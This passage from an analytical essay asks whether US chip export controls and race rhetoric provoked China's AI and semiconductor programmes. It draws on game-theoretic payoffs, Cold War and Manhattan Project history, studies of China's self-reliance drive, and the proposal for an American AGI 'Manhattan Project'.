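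Washington can upset this in two ways. It might restrict chip exports, which makes mutual restraint worse for China because China would be holding back without access to the best technology. If this cuts China's payoff from mutual restraint to 3.5, China accelerates even though its view of American intentions hasn't changed. Washington might instead leave exports alone but talk constantly about winning a race. If the talk raises China's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, China accelerates with the same payoffs as before.

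| Situation | China's estimate that the US will accelerate | Value of restraint | Value of acceleration | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Restrain |
| Control cuts payoff from mutual restraint to 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | Accelerate |
| Rhetoric raises the estimate | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Accelerate |
| Lone accelerator's payoff is 5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | Accelerate |

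Once China accelerates, the United States gets a payoff of 1 by accelerating too and 0 by holding back. An American president who says that China is accelerating and that America has to keep up is then telling the truth, because of what Washington did. This is a purer case of a self-created predicament than that of Robinson's driver, who can at least point to the muffler as a cause. Both governments made sensible choices at every step after the first, and both would have preferred the outcome they lost.

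The result depends on China having been close to the tipping point. If it had put the chance of American acceleration at only 0.1, restraint would still have been worth 3.15 after the export control, against 2.8 for acceleration. The result also depends on how the control affects acceleration, which is less rewarding with fewer chips. If the control also cuts the payoff from accelerating alone to 2.5, acceleration is worth 1.9 at China's original estimate of the chance of American acceleration, and China continues to restrain itself. So in this game, a control can provoke a rival only if it reduces the rival's expected payoff from restraint by more than its expected payoff from acceleration.

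Now suppose that a state which accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 3, because winning is better than any deal. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the other payoffs as they were at the start, accelerating gives China one point more than restraint, whatever it believes about the United States, so it would have accelerated even without the controls and rhetoric. Critics and defenders of American policy may therefore disagree mainly about whether this payoff is 3 or 5, that is, whether Chinese leaders would rather win or have both sides hold back. A payoff of 3 gives the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in superintelligence. Cooperation can still be the better choice if two states play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but that offers little comfort to anyone who expects the first winner to dominate for good.

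Jervis thinks the payoff for holding back alone affects the dilemma most strongly. If that payoff rises from 0 to 0.5, China restrains even after the rhetoric, because it expects 1.9 from restraint and 1.8 from racing. But rhetoric can also lower the payoff a government expects. If it hears every day that losing the AI race means permanent subjection, it may come to think that holding back alone would be worse than it had supposed.

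A British army memorandum of 1903 is an example of this reasoning going wrong. It assessed whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, a region on the border of Persia and Afghanistan where Britain and Russia competed. A railway would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off, but this was still preferable to letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. A state that leaves mutual restraint out of its reasoning in this way will always conclude that it should accelerate, however good the outcome of mutual restraint would be.

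### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to North America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, and his administration later planned for 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles.

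The missile gap favoured the United States. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he had found no Soviet lead. By September, satellite photographs had convinced analysts that the Soviet Union had at most 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the true number was smaller still. The danger that Americans had cited was therefore not real, so the question of prior fault does not arise. Their plea was at best an honest mistake, which might excuse the early spending but is a much weaker excuse for what the administration built after it knew the facts.

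Khrushchev is closer to the driver with the bad muffler. His boasts helped to frighten Americans into building missiles, and by 1962 he faced real American superiority. He could have foreseen this and kept quiet. But the US Navy had started work on its Polaris submarine missile before Sputnik was launched, so his boasts can explain only some of the size and speed of the American build-up.

Khrushchev answered American superiority partly by sending missiles to Cuba. Jervis, looking back in 2001, shows how hard it is to tell whether Khrushchev acted from fear or ambition. The crisis at first seemed to come from mutual fear, including American misperceptions of the pace of the Soviet missile programme. Later research suggested that Khrushchev wanted the missiles in Cuba to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds like ambition. But he cared about Berlin largely because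 he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which sounds like fear. Because a critic can reach almost any verdict on a state's motives by choosing how far back to look, the contribution test depends on what the rival did and would have done, not on its ultimate motives.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear of a rival. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning President Roosevelt that such work could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be pursuing it. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and began military research on uranium that year. Washington had done nothing to provoke that research, so an American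 who pleaded necessity in 1942 had no prior fault to answer for.

The fear of a German bomb also turned out to be wrong. By early 1942, before the American project was properly under way, the German army had stopped expecting a bomb in time to affect the war. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and were still working when Germany surrendered in May 1945. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. A state can plead necessity only while the danger lasts, but by the time it ends, a large programme usually has other reasons to continue.

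The project also helped to produce a danger from the Soviet Union. Szilárd had urged physicists to stop publishing on fission so that Germany would not learn from them. Hatz reports that the researcher Katja Grace found these efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. They may even have backfired in one respect, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies then stole secrets from the project. The secrecy and the bomb both affected what the Soviet Union did, although it was an ally at the time and neither was aimed at it.

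The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Americans who wanted a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb then made the rival argument in nearly the form it takes today. Jervis quotes them as saying, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The Soviet danger was real this time, and the United States had helped to bring it closer.

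Jervis finds it hard to imagine any reasonable American effort that would have persuaded Stalin not to build an atomic bomb, since he could never have felt secure while capitalists knew how to build such weapons and Communists didn't. This is a good argument that kinder diplomacy after Hiroshima would have failed, but not that Stalin would have built a bomb in the 1940s if the United States had never built one. The claim that he would have built one anyway is therefore unclear unless it specifies which earlier act is assumed not to have happened.

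### The contribution test

Applying the test to an earlier act that critics blame means asking whether it changed what the rival did or when, whether the rival would have done the same anyway, whether officials could have foreseen the effect, and whether they had a less provocative option. The first two questions are about cause. Timing matters because a rival that reaches dangerous AI two years sooner leaves everyone two years less to make it safe. The answers will usually be probabilities. Suppose a rival had a 50% chance of starting a crash programme, and a provocation raised this to 70%. If the programme then starts, the chance that it would not have started without the provocation is two in seven, assuming that the provocation could only have encouraged it. That is enough to call the provocation a contribution but not the cause. Saying that Washington "created" the Chinese threat is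 a much stronger claim than saying that it made the threat more likely or brought it forward.

The other two questions are about fault, and a state can contribute to a danger without being at fault, like the driver who had no way of knowing about the muffler. The standard for foresight should be what a careful official could have expected at the time, not what officials actually expected, because states habitually underestimate how threatening they look. The security dilemma has also been a textbook idea for decades, so a government can hardly claim that nobody thought its rival might react. But it might not have foreseen how far things would go, like Robinson's driver with the farmer's field.

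A state can be faulted for not taking a less provocative course only if that course would have protected it about as well. Such a course is harder to find than critics sometimes suggest. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can prove their peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If offensive and defensive uses of AI are as hard to tell apart as they look, a state that wants to reassure its rival may have to give up something it needs. But there is often a milder version of the same policy, such as a narrower export control or a speech that leaves out the word "race". If that version would have served just as well, the state had no good reason to ignore it.

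International law sets its own threshold for how much a state must have contributed to the threat before it loses the plea of necessity. In ethics, a state's contribution can be a matter of degree, and it may differ between acts by the same government. American chip controls might have changed a great deal in China while American speeches changed almost nothing, or the other way round.

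## Chip export controls and China's drive for self-reliance

Critics who say that Washington provoked China usually start with chips. American restrictions on chip sales allow a better test of that claim than speeches do, because the restrictions have dates and stated reasons, and much of China's response is public. But their opposing effects complicate the test. A country that can't buy advanced chips has more reason to make its own, though until it succeeds it has less compute for the AI that Washington fears.

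### From one company to a whole country

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop most of its business within weeks, and recovered only because Trump agreed to lift the ban in return for a large fine. In May 2019, citing alleged violations of sanctions on Iran, the department put ZTE's much bigger competitor Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. A year later it also stopped foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei, so Huawei lost its most important supplier, TSMC of Taiwan. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that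 industry observers see the Huawei decision as arguably the start of the new period of export controls.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its chip export controls from particular Chinese companies to the whole country. The new rules required a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer, or machinery for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also barred American engineers from helping such factories without permission. Officials would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, to speed up military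 decisions and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China was pouring resources into supercomputing and wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Critics say the controls provoked a Chinese programme, though American officials were already citing one when they imposed them.

The press release mentioned only weapons and repression, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim on 16 September. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The law firm Covington's briefing *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) calls his remarks a preview of the rules. A Chinese official who read the press release and Sullivan's remarks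 could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to hold back more than the Chinese army.

### Tightening, loosening and tightening again

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing slower chips for the Chinese market. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) that DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for the V3 and R1 models that made it famous. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on more chipmaking equipment, again to stop China making advanced chips for military use. The Biden administration's last big step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip sales. Trump's officials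 announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies.

Trump's policy on sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration began requiring licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China, and by August it was granting them. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 there, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. On 15 January the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) under which officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The seller had to show that American customers would not go short and that shipments to China would not exceed half of its American sales of the same chip. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before they left. The bureau said the change was necessary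 to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, which was much the same reason the Biden administration had given for refusing such sales.

Chinese companies could also rent American compute from data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a large amount of compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out at roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

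The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies restricting rented compute by what Chinese companies could do with it, such as training models that help to develop weapons, spy or spread disinformation. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Officials present the rule as an extension of the existing controls on shipping chips, and a ban on owning a chip would seem to make little sense if anyone could rent the same chip by the hour.

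### China's response

Chinese officials condemned the November rule within a day. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, and Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Trump was due in Shenzhen hours later for a summit where he expected to meet Xi. China had reacted similarly to the 2022 rules and had also filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. China's actions are better evidence than its protests, and the easiest to assign dates to are its spending, its orders to Chinese buyers and its restrictions on minerals.

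China set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* records a third in May 2024, worth $47.5 billion, or 344 billion yuan. The second fund was 47% bigger than the first and the third was 69% bigger than the second, so growth sped up only moderately after the 2022 rules. At the earlier rate, the third fund would still have reached about 300 billion yuan. But the second fund came five months after the Huawei decision, so the earlier rate may include a reaction to American pressure.

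In 2024 China's industry ministry also reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know* (2024) reported that in December 2024 Chinese industry groups advised caution about buying American chips.

In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its new rules, China banned sales of them to the United States. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and missiles, in response to Trump's tariffs. That autumn Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on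 30 October, each side suspended its latest measures for a year. The mineral restrictions were retaliation and did not increase China's supply of chips, but they gave Washington a reason to seek some self-reliance of its own.

### Did the controls create the drive or speed it up?

China's drive for self-reliance began before the United States imposed serious controls on Chinese chips in 2019, so the controls did not create it. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, points to the 2014 fund and to Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan that called for breakthroughs in chips. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes the American restrictions as an attempt to counter that plan, which suggests that China's programme helped to bring about the controls.

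FDD also quotes China's five-year plan for 2021–25 as proof that the drive came first. That is weaker evidence, because the planners wrote it after what happened to ZTE and Huawei. More importantly, FDD's dates can't rule out that threats to China's supplies sped up a programme that already existed.

In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that this is what happened. They agree that the drive is decades old, but think it had been failing because Chinese suppliers had too few customers. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips, and Chinese factories preferred foreign machines, because they were better, whatever the government told them. The controls created the demand that subsidies had not, because a company that might lose its American supplier overnight has a reason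 to give some business to a worse Chinese one. Those orders help the Chinese supplier improve.

The figures fit this account fairly well. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, even after seven years of heavy subsidy. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the 30% target in Made in China 2025. It reached 40% in etching and laying down thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip. If the share had grown from zero in 2014 to 15% in 2021 and continued at that pace, it would have reached 35% in about 2030, so the controls might have saved Chinese toolmakers about five years.

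This is probably an overestimate. A young industry often grows faster once its products are good enough to sell, and the subsidies of the 2010s may have needed a decade to pay off. A ban on foreign machines also raises the Chinese share even if Chinese companies make no more machines than before. But the departure of foreign suppliers doesn't fully explain the rise. American toolmakers told CSIS that many of them were still selling more to China each year, though much less than they would have if Chinese factories weren't deliberately designing their production lines to avoid American machines.

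CSIS uses other figures less carefully. It presents a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 as following the controls, but the new rules only took effect in October, so they can explain little of a fall over the whole year. Whatever help the controls gave, China's drive for self-reliance remained far behind schedule in 2025, when Chinese companies made only about 30% of the chips the country used, against a target of 70%.

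Chinese patents show a slower shift toward self-reliance that began long before any controls. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, translated 6.7 million Chinese patents and traced their scientific phrases to earlier research papers to see which countries' science they drew on. The share of phrases that originated in China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, a year before Biden's rules. Among phrases less than ten years old, China's share rose from 7% to 46%.

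A country whose inventors relied less and less on American science would eventually need fewer American products. But this is weak evidence of how fast it could replace them, because the method measures the use of ideas, not access to machines. A Chinese engineer can read a paper on printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and still be unable to buy the machine that does it, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A shared phrase also doesn't prove that an inventor used the paper it appears in.

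The best test of whether the controls drive China's self-reliance would be to lift them, and Trump partly did. FDD notes that when H20 sales resumed in August 2025, official guidance and state media in China warned companies not to rely on American chips. CSIS reports that after Trump approved the H200, the Chinese government urged a boycott "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to cap imports of advanced AI chips. FDD reads this as proof that self-reliance never depended on American policy. But a government that had been cut off once would also hesitate to depend on the same supplier again, particularly one that had changed its rules so often. CSIS quotes a comment from the Chinese side that escaping the American chokehold matters more in the long run than any temporary advance. So China's response shows that Washington can't easily undo the effect of the controls, but it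 doesn't show that the controls had no effect.

### What studies of Chinese companies found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect by comparing Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar ones that are not, but their results conflict. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. They found that being put on the Entity List significantly increased patent applications and research spending, mainly among companies with tough competitors and high costs. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also finds an increase among publicly traded manufacturers. It attributes to the Entity List a 16.58% rise the following year in research intensity, the share of a company's resources that goes on research. A company that had been spending 5% of its revenue on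 research would then spend about 5.8%. Part of the increase came through government subsidies, and it was larger in state-owned companies, so the state was reacting as well as the companies.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched targeted companies with similar ones between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity. The largest estimate comes from Chinese researchers who used data on nearly 1,000 companies from 2010 to 2020. They concluded that sanctions had raised research investment in the affected sectors by 52.9% but had also made innovation significantly more expensive, according to Chen in *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*. Higher spending doesn't prove faster progress, because some of it pays for redeveloping what companies could previously buy.

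These studies don't settle the question about national policy because they stop in 2022 or earlier, so they mostly measure the effect of targeting particular companies rather than the later rules that covered the whole country. Comparing targeted companies with untargeted ones can also mislead in either direction. If an untargeted company spends more because it fears being next, the comparison understates the effect. If Washington picks companies because they are growing fast, they might have spent more anyway, and the comparison would overstate it.

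*Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the wider flow of knowledge by counting monthly cross-border patent applications from 2015 to 2020 in 39,076 technical fields. It finds that US-China friction had no significant effect on this flow overall but seriously harmed it in a limited number of fields, especially where China was already close behind the United States. A Chinese substitute would also be easiest to develop in those fields.

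Only Jin and colleagues look directly at AI development. They counted how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub to work on them, in the five weeks around four American policy dates between August 2022 and December 2024. In projects related to large language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in China, or about one extra copy for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the United States. They also found that Chinese researchers shifted towards making AI run on less compute. They suggest that restrictions made freely available models more attractive to Chinese developers because the US government could not cut off access to them.

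This is not proof. The researchers had no record of where programmers lived, so they counted copying up to a certain hour as Chinese and later copying as American, which puts everyone in Europe and India into one group or the other. One of the four dates was the signing of a law to subsidise American chip factories, not an export control. DeepSeek also released V3 in the weeks after the December 2024 rule, which would have set many Chinese programmers to work even without the rule.

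### A weaker rival for now

The controls have also done some of what Washington wanted. Lee reports that the best Chinese-made phone chip, which Huawei launched in late 2025, performed about as well as the chips in three-year-old flagship phones. According to FDD, Huawei's AI chips have less memory bandwidth and weaker software than Nvidia's, so Chinese developers need more chips and more electricity to get the same result. FDD adds that Chinese founders have named the controls, not a lack of money or engineers, as their main constraint. The founders' statements are better evidence of the controls' effect than the lag of Chinese models, since American companies were ahead in AI before 2022 and have spent far more.

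Chinese commentators partly agree. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang in the Global Times saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time". Xiang pointed to the cost of building large training clusters and said that the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck for Chinese factories. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, expanded its capacity by only about 10% in the year to September 2026, across chips of all kinds. But Xiang expects China to match or beat the United States in making AI cheap enough for wide use. Others told the newspaper that Chinese chips can already handle much of inference, the work of running a trained model for its users, and that a halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch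 to Chinese chips.

In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the London think tank Chatham House doubts that chips still matter so much. It argues that AI developers increasingly make progress through better algorithms, and that DeepSeek produced a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. This weakens the case for controls less than it seems to, because better algorithms also help the side with more chips, and DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia hardware.

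Smuggling is a bigger problem. Chatham House calls it reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged transit points. FDD counters that a black market shows that the controls hurt, because smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches, often at high prices and without warranties, while training a large model takes thousands of matching chips for weeks. Renting avoids these difficulties because the chips stay in one well-run data centre abroad. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

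Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the effect of these leaks in *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies under two scenarios. In the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and renting, and stops H200 sales. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

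| Scenario | American lead in compute in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would raise the American lead in compute over Chinese companies in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If American compute is the same either way, Chinese companies would, without strict enforcement, get about half of their compute that year by smuggling chips, renting abroad or buying H200s.

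The figures for 2030 allow a rough test of the critics' argument. If the critics are entirely right that strict enforcement makes China's chip industry grow quickly and deals keep it weak, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. If they are even partly wrong, the lead would be larger under strict enforcement. On these numbers, provoking China would not reduce the American lead in compute before 2030. But the figures describe scenarios, and Goujon and Reynolds expect a muddle between the two. The figures also stop in 2030. After that, China might still be vulnerable to American controls if it bought American chips, but not if it had a strong chip industry of its own.

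Loose enforcement looks bad from both points of view. In the game described earlier, a control can provoke a rival only if it lowers the rival's payoff from restraint more than its payoff from acceleration. China resents a control regardless of how well it works, but smuggled and rented chips make acceleration easier. Publicizing a control without enforcing it well therefore brings Washington and Beijing closer to the outcome critics fear.

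### Applying the contribution test

The controls sped up China's drive for self-reliance more than they changed its direction. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014 and would have kept subsidising one without them, but Chinese buyers would probably have avoided its products for several more years. The exact number is uncertain, but five looks like the upper end.

American politicians who refuse to slow down, however, cite the danger of Chinese AI, not Chinese chips, and the controls have so far probably made Chinese AI weaker. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek or Alibaba would have stopped building frontier models if Nvidia had been free to sell them anything. So if an American pleads necessity in 2026 because of Chinese models, the controls did not create that threat. In the 2030s, when China may make advanced chips in huge numbers, it will be harder to deny that the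 controls contributed to the threat.

US officials could foresee that China would try to replace what it could no longer buy. The October 2022 rules covered chipmaking machines as well as chips, which makes little sense unless officials expected China to try to make its own chips. They had also seen how Beijing reacted to the ZTE and Huawei cases. The Boston Consulting Group had warned in March 2020 that broad restrictions would drive Chinese customers to other suppliers and could end American leadership in semiconductors. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that China would develop chipmaking machines itself if it could not buy them.

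The scale of the reaction was harder to predict. CSIS writes that policymakers "presumably recognized" that China would try harder, but doubts whether they foresaw how fast and intense its response would be, or how much it would expand production of older chips. Robinson's careless driver could say much the same about the forest fire, but the excuse is weaker for the officials who announced the rules. According to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, another law firm's briefing, senior officials hailed the rules as a paradigm shift, so they had little reason to be surprised if China treated them as one.

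Washington could have taken a less provocative course by keeping its controls on chipmaking machines while selling China chips a generation or two old, in the hope that buyers would stay with Nvidia. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argued for roughly this policy, saying that tighter controls would only hasten Chinese self-reliance. It might have worked in 2022, when Chinese companies still preferred American chips. By the time Trump tried something like it with the H20 and H200, Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy them. The policy would also have given Chinese developers more compute, a real drawback if officials were right about the military danger.

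Other improvements would have required much smaller sacrifices. Sullivan could have justified the rules by their military purpose alone, without promising to keep as large a lead as possible. Successive administrations could also have kept to one policy. Instead, Chinese buyers learned from each new restriction that they might lose an American supplier at any time, and each relaxation gave them some of the compute that the restrictions had denied them.

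## National AI projects and the rival project each one cites

Washington designed its chip controls to slow a rival's programme, whereas a national AI plan sets out a programme that the rival can cite as a reason for a bigger one. American and Chinese officials have published such plans since 2016, often citing other countries' efforts to justify them. Whether the two countries provoked each other depends partly on whether they described each other accurately and on which plans received any money.

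### From the White House reports to the chip controls

In October 2016, the Obama White House published two documents on AI, neither of which called for a race. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* advised the federal government to monitor other countries' progress in AI. The other, a research strategy, correctly noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The number of articles is a poor measure of their quality, however.

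Nine months later China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which stated that major developed countries had made AI a central part of their strategies for competitiveness and national security. This slightly exaggerated the American position, since the White House had written more about research, regulation and jobs than about security. China also had other reasons to hurry. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players in 2016 and 2017, which many in China took as a sign that their country was behind.

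China's State Council wanted the country to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The American journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, thinks Americans have read too much into this. The State Council's 2030 target for the Chinese AI industry was one trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in 2024 money. One forecast puts the world market that year at $827 billion and the American share at $224 billion, so China could hit its target and still be in second place. But a country can have the best technology without the biggest market, and the State Council also said it wanted world-leading theories and technologies. Americans were right that China hoped to lead, though the 2030 goal does not describe building a superintelligence.

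In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The warning was fair about China's plans and progress. By 2022 up to half of the researchers at a leading AI conference were Chinese. The warning was less fair about resources, because American companies have spent far more on AI than Chinese ones.

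The exchange over chips is the best-documented part of the chain. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, connects several people with the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at Schmidt's commission. Thea Rozman Kendler of the Commerce Department defended the controls by citing the 2030 goal that Chinese officials had published. Chinese officials then cited the controls to justify a bigger chip programme.

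### An AGI project that nobody found

According to the *New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep pace with it. One of the officials later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Nobody has since produced evidence that the project existed. The national plan China published that year was about building up an industry.

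The claim seems to have had little effect. OpenAI got its billions from investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft, and there is no sign that Washington started a programme because of what Altman said. But the episode shows how officials can hear the rival argument from someone who would profit if they believed it.

Seven years later, an official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), proposed that the United States build what Altman had said China was building. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating for supplies. Anna Tong noted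 in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, for Reuters, that the commissioners did not suggest any specific investment strategies.

The commissioners wrote that China was using subsidies to seek "global dominance in key sectors", including chips, robotics and AI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, they also called the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. Both statements were defensible, but one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for support and found that it mentioned AGI only where the commissioners recommended an American project.

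Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, gave a different reason to Axios (2025). He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to wait for American intelligence agencies to find out. The worry has some basis. In September 1949, American analysts thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one. DeepSeek's success also surprised many Americans two months after the Commission made its proposal.

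But Kuiken's assumption would justify an American race whatever China was doing. It replaces the first premise of the rival argument, that the rival will build dangerous AI, with the claim that nobody can be sure it won't. That uncertainty is a good reason to spend more on intelligence gathering, but a much weaker reason to speed up a technology that could escape human control, and Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way". A secret Chinese AGI project would also be hard to run without a huge number of chips in a few places, and Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather compute in this way.

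Congress has not set up the project, but Beijing might still take it seriously because Helberg later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

### What Chinese leaders want from AI

Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said they want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. Chinese companies, he said, are competing mainly to make models cheap to run, get people to use them, and put AI into robots, cars and other machines. China's military and security agencies have also long wanted AI for both attack and defence.

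Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, as Chan acknowledged. But Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

China's national plans mostly support Chan. According to Transformer, the State Council mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence in the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this may mean less than it seems to in English, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, had already told officials to pay attention to general-purpose AI in April 2023, five months after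 ChatGPT came out and 19 months before the Review Commission proposed a race. Nothing Chinese leaders have published suggests that the American proposal increased their interest.

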